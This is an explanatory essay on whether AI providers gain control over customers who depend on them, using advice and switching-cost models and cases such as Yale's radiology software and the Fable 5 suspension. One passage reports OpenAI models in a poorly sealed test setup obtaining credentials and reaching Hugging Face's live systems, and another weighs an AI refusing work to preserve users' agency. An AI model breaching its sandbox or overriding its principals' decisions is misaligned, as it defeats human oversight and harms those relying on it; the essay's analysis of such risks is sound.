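# Dependence on AI Solution Providers: Who Holds Control, and Whether Competition Among AI and Human Providers Preserves It

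## What does it mean to say that control lies with whoever supplies the solutions?

People and organisations depend on AI solution providers when they rely on AI supplied by others to solve their problems and would be worse off if the supply stopped. A provider is any firm, public body or person that supplies solutions to other people's problems, whether through AI or human work. Critics of technology, and more recently researchers on AI risk, have argued that such reliance shifts control, meaning the effective power to set goals, choose means and change course. People with a problem may keep every legal right to decide while the provider in practice determines which problems to solve, how, and on whose terms.

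Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut, shows how such reliance begins. In 2026 it agreed to use Rad AI's software for its radiology reports, the written findings that radiologists send to the doctors who order scans. The group has five hospital campuses and more than 16 outpatient imaging centres, and performs over 700,000 radiology exams a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad AI inks deal to deploy AI reporting across Yale's imaging network* (2026). The change came as Microsoft was retiring PowerScribe 360, an older reporting program. Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health System deploys Rad AI solutions across its network* reports a 12% rise in efficiency in one week of the roll-out, and cites Rad AI's claim that its customers account for nearly half of all medical imaging in the United States.

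The hospital keeps formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Its managers can end the contract, and its radiologists are responsible for the reports. Others may hold real authority, the effective influence over what the managers and radiologists decide. The hospital's dependence is the amount it would lose if Rad AI withdrew. That loss depends on its outside option, which is the best it could do without this provider (perhaps buying from a rival or going back to plain dictation), and on the switching cost, the money and effort a move would take. Rad AI may in turn need chips, cloud computing or AI models from other firms, its upstream suppliers. The hospital's dependence is probably modest at present, because its radiologists can still read a scan and word a report without Rad AI. The worry is about a future hospital that also buys the reading of scans, no longer trains anyone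 to do it, and finds that all the rival products run on the same few models.

### The argument in five premises

1. AI solves more and more problems better or more cheaply than people can. (Empirical.)
2. People and organisations therefore hand those problems over to AI. (Empirical.)
3. Their ability to solve the problems in any other way shrinks. (Empirical.)
4. Whoever supplies solutions that others cannot do without can set the terms of supply and shape the goals that the solutions serve. (Partly conceptual. A supplier has leverage over anyone who depends on it, more or less by definition; whether it uses that leverage, and whether leverage over price extends to goals, are empirical matters.)
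5. The suppliers are few. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that a few suppliers come to control problem-solving. Premise 5 establishes that the suppliers are few, and premise 4 largely depends on this too. If there were many independent suppliers, each customer would have a good alternative to any one of them.

The premises are not equally well supported. For the first, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a preview of an Anthropic model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser on its own. For the second, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, which put AI adoption among physicians at 81%. But adoption can mean occasional use, and a doctor who lets software take notes has handed over very little. At the other extreme, *Who's in Charge?*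 (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a group of users who consulted it compulsively, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about medicine, law, parenting and whether to shower or eat first.

None of this establishes premise 3, since people can use a tool daily and still be able to manage without it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) name two ways people could lose this ability: skills fade after long use of AI, and organisations cut staff on the sometimes false assumption that AI will replace them.

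On premise 4, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, reports that model providers can impose opaque or non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility and leave downstream firms with the risk. This is evidence about control over terms, but not yet about control over goals.

Whether premise 5 is true depends on which part of the supply chain one looks at. An analyst in AuntMinnieEurope's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector* tracked around 30 providers of AI platforms for radiology worldwide. That is not a monopoly, although the exit of one owner, Bayer, removed nearly 10% of the sector's spending. Further up the chain, only a few companies can build the largest models, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them, according to a figure cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

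AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* makes a closely related argument ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). In it, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions to them, the systems also manoeuvre themselves into decisions that nobody gave them, and humans lose control of the future. The argument about providers does not require that manoeuvring. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by possessing software that far outperforms them, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet, and this applies to the argument about providers too. The reply depends on the word "possessing". The accountant's copy of the spreadsheet software keeps working whatever its maker does, whereas the provider of a hosted AI service can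 change it, change its price or turn it off. If that reply is right, superiority alone is not enough to support premise 4, and the argument also requires that the supplier keep control of the supply.

### What control is

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to the ability to "set and get goals". In their terms, an entity (a person, a company, even a research community) sets the goals and uses a system to achieve them. For example, a hospital that wants every urgent scan read within the hour is an entity, and its scanners, staff and software are its system.

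Control in this sense has four requirements. First, the entity must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or are no longer worth pursuing. A hospital that can choose only among the priorities its software offers has lost some of this ability. Second, the system needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. If a hospital learns its error rate solely from the provider's own dashboard, its sensing may be unreliable. Third, the system needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to cope with the range of conditions it faces. A hospital that can read scans on normal days but not during an outage lacks it. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole where they meet. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, but it need not share their personal goals.

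Different parties can hold control at different levels. A delivery company does not steer each truck, and would probably deliver fewer parcels if it tried. Giving up control over small matters can strengthen control over large ones, so handing a task to AI is not in itself a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment so long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

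Chin and colleagues also express their definition as a function. Let g be a goal and s a system, and let f(g, s) = yes when s can reliably realise g. An entity is in control of g if it has available some s for which f(g, s) = yes. If every such system available to the hospital contains the same provider, the hospital is in control of g only as long as that provider keeps supplying. Once the provider leaves, the hospital has no system that works, even though its legal position may not have changed.

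The psychologist Julian Rotter used "locus of control" to mean a person's belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions or on outside forces such as luck and powerful people. Chin and colleagues cite psychologist Ellen Skinner's distinction between objective and subjective control. Rotter's concept concerns subjective control, while the argument about providers concerns objective control. Someone whose AI agent gets everything done may feel more in control than ever, yet be unable to do any of it if the service stops.

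### One firm, shared suppliers, or AI as a class

We can tell what a customer depends on by imagining that part of the supply is removed and looking at what remains. If a single firm withdrew while its rivals carried on, a customer who would still lose a great deal is dependent on that firm. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on what A controls and falls as B gains alternatives. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies this rule to AI assistants that keep a record of a person's commitments and preferences. The assistant becomes more useful as the record grows, but a person who cannot take the record to another provider must start again without it if they leave.

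A customer may have several providers and still depend on an upstream supplier that they share. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* raises the possibility that health care, finance, e-commerce and education all come to rely on the same few model providers, so that one failure spreads through all of them. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were then the company's most capable models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice and had no redress under their contracts. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic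 Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. But a customer with two competing providers, both built on Fable 5 alone, would have lost both at the same time.

People would still depend on AI as a class even if every firm and every upstream supplier had a rival. The social critic Ivan Illich, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), called this kind of dependence a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand dominates. If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person can still drink water. A radical monopoly exists when a type of product dominates to the point where it "rules out natural competence". Illich's main example is the car, which had shaped Los Angeles so thoroughly that it practically ruled out getting around on foot or by bicycle, regardless of whether residents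 drove Chevrolets or Fords.

Cars gained their radical monopoly by reshaping cities as well as by being faster than walking. In Illich's phrase, they created distance, because highways took up land and cut through neighbourhoods, which made it harder to get around without a car. In Mexico, undertakers at first had trouble finding clients because families still knew how to bury their dead. Funeral homes then gained control over new cemeteries, and legislation began to make their services compulsory. A radical monopoly of AI over radiology would likewise need more than accurate software. Staffing levels, record systems and insurers' rules would have to depend on the software so heavily that even a hospital with competent human readers could no longer provide radiology without it. Such a monopoly is hard to achieve and comes in degrees, as the difference in car dependence between Los Angeles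 and an old European city suggests.

Illich also doubted that better-informed consumers would help. He argued that when buyers organise to get safer and more durable cars, they come to trust cars more, and each success makes society more dependent on cars. If the same holds for AI, competition could make customers less dependent on each provider but more dependent on AI as a whole.

### Machines in control, or an elite

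The idea that people might slide into such a position without choosing it reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quotes at length a passage that Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people. People might then "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even though they never deliberately gave up power and the machines never seized it. Each step would be reasonable, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would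 amount to suicide. Later writers have studied a broader version of this drift, called gradual disempowerment.

In the passage's other scenario, humans keep control of the machines. The average person may control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work.

Joy learned only on turning the page that the passage had been written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still felt compelled to answer his reasoning. That reasoning has gaps. Kaczynski asserts that the elite will be tiny, and his only support is the remark that it already is. He also doesn't consider the arrangement closest to the present one, in which several firms compete under the laws of different states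 for customers who can still do part of the work themselves.

His two branches are nonetheless worth separating, because "whoever supplies the solutions" could mean a provider's owners or the AI. Owners hold control if they can set and reset the AI's goals, observe what it does, and correct or stop it. The AI holds control if it sets and achieves its own goals and the owners can no longer reset those goals, observe what it does, or correct or stop it. Chin and colleagues treat an AI as an entity when its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. They also maintain that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

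In July 2026, OpenAI was running several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in a test environment that it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that they did as instructed, which was to find complex paths through a computer system. They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and did not properly seal the environment. If this account is right, OpenAI's loss of control does not imply that the models gained it.

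Owners do not always have final control either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic still owned its models but could not decide who might use them. The claim that control lies with the supplier is therefore too simple if taken literally, since the final decision here belonged to a government that supplied no solutions.

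The customer's remedies also depend on who holds control. Owners who abuse their position can face lawsuits, regulation and lost business. If AI systems themselves held control, switching owners would achieve little unless the systems differed too. This leaves two questions. The first is whether competition among providers helps. A competitor is an obvious remedy for dependence on one firm, but a doubtful one if the competitors share a supplier, and perhaps no remedy if the dependence is on AI as a class. The second is whether it matters if some providers are human, in the strict sense that their people could still solve the problem if no AI were available.

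## How can a supplier gain control while the customer still makes the decisions?

An adviser can gain real authority by knowing more than the person who makes the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens in hierarchies within firms, such as when executives rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less often has no good reason to. A customer and an AI provider can have much the same relationship.

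### A model of advice

Suppose a hospital is choosing how to have its scans read at night. It has at least three options, which look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be a disaster. It can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Its best option is worth 1. The adviser has its own favourite, perhaps the option that sells the most software. This favourite is worth *a* to the hospital on average, where *a* is greater than 0 and at most 1. The closer *a* is to 1, the better the adviser's interests match the hospital's.

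The hospital investigates and has probability E of learning what each option is worth. This effort reduces its payoff by E²/2, so each further increase in E reduces the payoff by more than the last. The adviser has probability e of learning the same facts, and if it does, it proposes its own favourite option. An informed hospital ignores the proposal and picks its own best option. An uninformed hospital accepts the proposal, because accepting is worth a, doing nothing is worth 0, and guessing could bring disaster. If neither is informed, the hospital does nothing.

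The hospital's expected payoff is therefore

E + (1 − E) × e × a − E²/2,

where E is the gain from choosing for itself, (1 − E) × e × a is the gain from accepting advice, and E²/2 is the cost of investigating. When the hospital becomes informed, it gets 1 instead of the a × e it could have expected from the adviser. A little more knowledge is thus worth 1 − ae and costs E, and the hospital does best to investigate up to the point where the two are equal:

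E = 1 − ae.

Let a be 0.8, and compare an adviser that knows the answer half the time with one that knows it 95% of the time.

| | Weaker adviser (e = 0.5) | Stronger adviser (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chooses for itself | 60% | 24% |
| Adviser's proposal goes through | 20% | about 72% |
| Nobody is informed and nothing happens | 20% | about 4% |
| Hospital's payoff | 0.58 | about 0.79 |

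The hospital signs off on every decision in both columns. With the stronger adviser, its payoff is more than a third higher, but it has lost real authority over most of the decisions it signs. Nobody has deceived the hospital, and investigating more than it does would not be in its interest.

The hospital has also become more dependent. If the stronger adviser suddenly withdrew, the payoff would fall from 0.79 to 0.21 until the hospital could resume its own investigations. With the weaker adviser, it would fall only from 0.58 to 0.42. Once the hospital was investigating again, the payoff would recover to 0.50 in either case, but only if investigating cost no more than before. It would cost more if the staff had lost the skill.

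The example also suggests how an adviser's influence could extend to goals. Suppose the stronger adviser begins to favour itself more, so that a falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the hospital does not notice. The hospital keeps accepting the proposals, and its payoff drops to 0.50, the same as with no adviser. Whether it would notice depends on whether it can judge the service it buys.

In Aghion and Tirole's own model, unlike in this example, the adviser chooses how hard to work, and a human adviser works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule the result. The boss can therefore benefit from giving up some control. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, as a credible promise not to interfere. But an AI model's developer largely settles its ability before the customer asks it anything, which is why the example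 holds e fixed. A customer who stops checking the AI model's work therefore gains only the saved effort.

They also assume that the cost of investigating becomes infinitely steep as E approaches 1, so nobody can be certain of becoming informed. The cost E²/2 lacks this property, and a hospital without an adviser would choose E = 1. This doesn't affect the figures in the table, but the 0.50 for a hospital on its own is a little high.

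Overload and urgency shift more real authority to the adviser. If the hospital has to supervise four such decisions at once, and the burden depends on its total effort, then E falls from 0.24 to 0.06 for each decision and the stronger adviser settles about 89% of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the practical question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee with few errors and without excessive fatigue. A boss who must decide quickly also makes only a cursory check, and one who trusts the adviser enough makes none. AI agents that produce many proposals at high speed would create both overload and urgency.

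### Why an organisation might want a worse AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation with both an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the organisation's best option with a known probability, *r*, at no extra cost. The employee must make an effort to learn about the options, and then prefers one whose value to the organisation is *a*. If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI fails, so the employee has less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues ask whether people will "fall asleep at the wheel".

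In their simplest case, the employee becomes informed with probability 1 − r, and the organisation's payoff is r + (1 − r)² × a. If a is again 0.8, the employee makes a full effort without any AI, and the organisation gets 0.8. With an AI that is right half the time, it gets only 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7. The AI is worth using only if it finds the best option at least 75% of the time. Giving the employee the final say doesn't make a mediocre AI worth using, because the employee still relies on it as a backstop. The threshold then rises to 80%.

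An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI even when a better one costs nothing. If employees keep the final say, the organisation may also benefit from an AI biased towards options they dislike, because they will work harder to prevent those options from being chosen.

These are theoretical results, and they matter less as AI improves. At r = 0.95 the organisation gets 0.95, far more than the employee could achieve alone, and its best choice in the model is to replace the employee. Unlike the organisation in the model, a hospital that buys a hosted service does not control how reliable its AI is, and its provider is unlikely to offer a deliberately worse product. Still, the mechanism applies to any organisation that relies on its staff to catch what the AI misses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds on this mechanism and argues that the effort people put into verification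 determines whether AI augments their work and keeps their experience in active use.

### When employees give control away

An organisation may also lose real authority through choices that none of its managers made. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker puts in the effort, but most of the loss from a failure falls on the employer.

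In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort, and that the worker is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking is pointless. Handing the task over then lowers the worker's expected payoff from success by 1.4 units but saves 3 in effort, so even a worker who makes no error and doesn't overrate the AI will hand it over. The employer loses 2.6 units in expected success and recovers only 0.9 from its share of the saved effort.

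A better AI can make this worse. If a task takes the worker only 1 unit of effort, it isn't worth handing over to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. It becomes worth handing over once the AI reaches 70%, and the success rate on that worker's tasks then falls from 75% to 70%. The change is also abrupt, because in the basic version of the model a worker hands over either everything or nothing. A very small difference in ability can therefore separate someone who does all the work from someone who does none of it. The switch becomes gradual if heavy delegation carries an increasing penalty. Workers who are good at catching errors fare much better, and the AI can make them more valuable to their employers.

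Huang and colleagues use one clinician's chest X-ray readings to show how to fit the model to real data. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. These results fit the model's account, but a difference of two cases for a single clinician is not evidence for it, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

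*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes one response, a policy under which an organisation continuously revises the AI's authority as it learns from experience. This would presumably work best where someone other than the AI tells the organisation how decisions turned out. A hospital whose radiologists have stopped checking the AI's work, for example, would have little to learn from.

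### Whose goals the advice serves

The models so far take the fit between the adviser's aims and the customer's as given, but in practice the provider does much to set it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial AI model. The provider trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty. The organisation that buys it writes the standing instructions and designs the workflow. Its employees word the questions and judge the answers. Neither the organisation nor its employees can undo the training, so an organisation that delegates a judgement to the model also lets the provider choose the limits on that judgement. Park calls this "stacked delegation".

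The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a customer can get from a model. Park defines it by how far the model's answers can move from those it gives to a neutrally worded question, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model recommends option B 90% of the time under neutral wording, a customer with good reasons to prefer option A needs a shift of at least 0.51 units to make A the usual recommendation. The required shift rises to 1.61 units at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A strong default can therefore be practically impossible to reverse with better prompting.

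Park tested this on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. The models made 20 management decisions, each with two options, and ranked the interests of different stakeholders in a further set of tasks. Llama is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, so Park could isolate the effect of the training. After training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were at least comparably rigid. Training also changed which stakeholders Llama favoured but did not make it neutral between them.

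This is better evidence of influence over goals than one-sided contract terms are, but it comes from constructed scenarios. Some of the rigidity is also deliberate, because training a model not to give harmful advice also narrows the legitimate advice it can give. And a manager who knows enough can ignore a rigid recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the provider's values affect the decisions the customer is uninformed about, and the number of such decisions grows as the adviser improves.

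### What people do in real conversations

One of several ways Aghion and Tirole suggest to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. *Who's in Charge?* contains something close to this for private users of AI. Its four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales: their potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, to replace users' value judgements with the AI's, and to lead users into actions that don't fit their own values.

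Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. There were signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

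In the moderate and severe cases, users mostly asked to be told what to do. They requested scripts and verdicts, accepted them with little change, and seldom objected. This looks like rubber-stamping, except that many of these users could have worked out the answer themselves, since nobody knows better than they do what they want to say to, for example, a former partner.

The rates in *Who's in Charge?* measure how often outcomes are distorted, not how much control people hand over. The paper states explicitly that deference and loss of skill are not disempowering in themselves. A programmer who leaves all the technical decisions to Claude and gets good software would score "none". The study therefore provides little evidence about who holds real authority, and more about how often handing it over goes badly for private users. It probably undercounts those cases, because the researchers saw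 each conversation in isolation and many people who regret a decision never return to tell the AI. The ratings are also rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels. The figures also come from one provider's product, whose users may differ from those of its rivals.

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, but could not establish why. People may have grown more willing to confide in AI, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

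### Would an aligned provider make the transfer harmless?

If the provider wants exactly what the customer wants, real authority passes to someone who uses it as the customer would have, and it is hard to see what the customer has lost. *Who's in Charge?* compares providers to doctors, who control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. Medicine deals with this through ethical training and the principle of patient autonomy, and most patients do not want to treat themselves.

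Alignment would not prevent the transfer of control. In the hospital example, raising a from 0.8 to 1 lowers E from 0.24 to 0.05, because a customer has the least reason to check an adviser it can fully trust. The adviser then determines about 90% of the decisions, and the hospital's payoff rises to 0.95. Anyone who objects on the grounds of alignment therefore has to argue that the transfer does no harm.

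Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) argue in *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* that an AI can be truthful and follow a person's intent, yet still leave that person with less agency in the long run. In their view, intent can be manipulated, so an AI that influences what people want can satisfy them while limiting what they can do later. They propose that AI systems should explicitly evaluate how an interaction will affect a person's future agency, and treat preserving it as a goal in its own right.

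A customer can lose control to a supplier even without being manipulated. Suppose a hospital's managers want the AI to read more of the scans each year, and each year it does so accurately. After ten years the hospital may have no one who can read a scan, even though the AI followed the managers' intent at every step and they never decided to give up the ability.

Some evidence also suggests that what people approve of at the time differs from what they endorse later. *Who's in Charge?* found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average, but did so much less often than average when they had actually acted against their values. A provider that trained its AI on immediate approval might therefore teach it to take over too much. However, when the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers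 during training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much.

An AI can follow people's intent without preserving their agency, but losing some agency isn't necessarily bad. People often intend to give it up, as when they hire an accountant so they no longer have to think about tax. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. An AI that refused to read scans to keep a hospital's radiologists in practice would be overriding the hospital's decision for the hospital's own good. Mitelut and colleagues have also argued that AI systems, not people, must increasingly evaluate effects on agency. This would let the provider also decide how much agency each customer should keep.

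A more modest version of their argument is more convincing. A provider whose aims match the customer's today may not stay that way, and a customer who has kept some ability to decide is better protected if they diverge, as with the adviser whose proposals lose half their value to the customer. That ability also helps when the supply stops for reasons unrelated to the provider's aims, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. On this view, agency is worth preserving because it protects the customer, and how much to preserve depends on how much harm a failure would do. A hospital has good reason to keep some people who can read scans, but less reason to keep people who can schedule meetings by hand.

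Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that even an AI that always acted in people's best interests would harm them in a way no reward could make up for. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged legally unable to make them. The claim about harm is too strong, since patients sensibly let a surgeon decide for them during an operation. The comparison also fails in one respect, because a customer can dismiss a provider, while a person under conservatorship cannot simply dismiss the guardian. Krook expects that freedom to disappear as institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. Until then, a customer who has lost real authority over most decisions can still decide whether to stay with the provider, which matters a good deal.

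## When does being able to switch providers protect the customer?

The freedom to leave protects a customer more when there are good alternatives. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* treats A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A, which is based on how much B wants the service and whether B could get it elsewhere. A hospital depends more on a firm that reads its scans than on one that sends its appointment reminders, but it depends less on either if another firm could do the job nearly as well.

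Providers also depend on customers for income. Emerson lists four ways the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. It can care less about what the stronger party offers, find other sources of it, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party cannot play them off against one another. A competitive market mainly helps the customer find other sources.

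Franz Böhm, a German jurist who had worked on cartels in the economics ministry in the 1920s, made perhaps the broadest claim for such a market. In a 1961 essay, he called competition the greatest and most ingenious instrument in history for stripping away power. A customer with a better offer can switch without having to discover and prove that a firm is abusing its position, as a regulator must. Böhm wanted the state to enforce competition by law, because he expected firms left to themselves to form cartels. His claim is about the power of private firms, so it is less reassuring about a government that can give orders to all of them.

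The economist Albert Hirschman was more doubtful. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between exit, which means leaving a provider over bad service, and voice, which means complaining in the hope of improvement. The Nigerian railway had puzzled Hirschman because it ran badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about service had switched to trucks and stopped complaining, while public money covered the lost revenue, so the railway lost its most useful critics without being hurt enough to improve. Hirschman also noticed that rival firms with the same fault can survive by exchanging unhappy customers, each of whom hopes the next firm will be better. If AI models from different firms share a bias, a customer could try them all and never learn that they all have it.

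### How far a provider can go before the customer leaves

Suppose a customer will need AI for three more years. After subtracting the price, provider A is worth 100 a year to the customer and rival B is worth 95. Switching to B would have a one-time cost of 30. Doing without AI would be worth 20 a year.

Staying with A brings the customer 300 over the three years, and moving to B brings 3 × 95 − 30 = 255. A can therefore worsen its terms by up to 45 in total, or 15 a year, before the customer would do better by leaving. It might raise the price, lower the quality or demand more of the customer's data. Five of those 15 come from A's better service, and the other 10 from the cost of moving, spread over three years.

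At that limit the customer gets 85 a year. If A improved its service until it was worth 150, the customer could still count on only 85, because A could then take 65. The rival's offer and the cost of switching to it determine the minimum the customer can count on, however good A's service becomes.

A three-year contract holds A to 15 a year, or 45 in total. Without one, A can wait until the last year, when a move has only one year left to pay for itself, and then take 5 + 30 = 35. A customer who expects this will accept only 5 in each of the first two years, so the total is still 45. A customer who assumes every year that the current terms will last accepts 15, then 20, then 35, and loses 70.

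So far B's terms have stayed the same. If every provider instead imposes the same worse terms, moving to B never helps, so the customer gives up AI only when it is worth less than doing without it. The limit is then 100 − 20 = 80 a year. The table adds a few variations, including a human provider whose service is worth 60 a year once the customer has paid the cost of moving.

| What the customer can fall back on | Worth per year | Most that A can take per year |
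|---|---|---|
| Rival B, on its present terms | 85 | 15 |
| Rival B, which also pays the cost of moving | 95 | 5 |
| A human provider, if all AI providers worsen their terms alike | 60 | 40 |
| Doing without, if all AI providers worsen their terms alike | 20 | 80 |
| Nothing, because the customer can no longer manage without AI | 0 | 100 |

Competition between two AI providers protects the customer from either one. If all AI providers raise prices or restrict service at the same time, the customer can rely only on what it can do without them, alone or with human help. This can happen without collusion, for example if a shared supplier raises its prices to all of them or a government imposes the same restrictions on them all.

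### Second sources

Buyers of computer chips used to protect themselves by refusing to rely on a part that only one firm made. When IBM built its 1981 personal computer around an Intel processor, it wanted a second company to be able to make the chip. Intel licensed several firms, including AMD, with which it signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement in 1982. A second source protects the buyer more than an ordinary rival does, because its product is interchangeable with the original. The same software runs on both, so the 30 in the example drops to almost nothing.

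Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini's *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) explains why a monopolist might invite a competitor in, as Intel did. A computer maker has to spend heavily to design a machine around a chip, and the chip's price may rise afterward. Fearing this, the computer maker may choose another chip. By licensing a competitor, the monopolist makes a believable promise not to exploit its buyers later, and so wins buyers it would otherwise have lost.

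Intel stopped making that promise when it no longer needed to. When it introduced the 386 processor in 1985, a great deal of software ran only on its design, and it declined to license the new chip to AMD. AMD went to arbitration and brought out a compatible chip of its own in 1991. For more than five years, most computer makers had only one source for the 386.

AI customers can easily mistake several sellers of one model for several sources. Companies could buy Fable 5 from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but the clouds lost the model when Anthropic disabled it in June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could promise only to re-enable it there as quickly as possible. An open-weight model comes closer to a true second source because any firm with suitable computers, including the customer, can run an identical copy.

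### What makes an AI agent hard to leave

Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can open a rival chatbot in another browser tab. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, is harder to replace, partly because it has stored a record of the user. The text of that record is easy to copy. In March 2026, Anthropic offered a prompt that people could give a rival's assistant to make it write out what it had stored, which they could then paste into Claude. This transfers the facts, but the new assistant may not use them as well as the old one did.

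An agent may also have permission to read a company's email, place orders and change its records. If the company switches providers, its security staff must decide whether to trust the new provider with this access, and the company must then grant each permission again.

For an organisation, the largest obstacle to switching is probably the work it has built around one model. Employees have worded their instructions to suit the model and learned where it tends to go wrong. A replacement may be better on average and still fail in different places, so the organisation has to test everything again. A hospital would have to repeat its clinical checks before it used another model on its scans.

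Laws and technology can lower these costs. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, let different models use the same connections to other software, and AI agents can do much of the rewriting that a move requires. Rivals may even pay the cost of moving to win a customer, as in the second row of the table, but the customer is then tied to the rival and will face a cost to move again. In a 2007 survey of the research on lock-in, Farrell and the economist Paul Klemperer describe a common pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs, in which firms compete fiercely for customers who are not yet locked in and then charge them more once they are.

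Terms other than price can also get worse. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the change hurt it with customers. Competition evidently exerted some pressure, but too little to prevent the change.

### Users who complained: GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many people preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some treated it as a companion. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but ordinary subscribers could not get the same model from any rival. Users protested and threatened to cancel. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised plenty of notice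 before any future removal.

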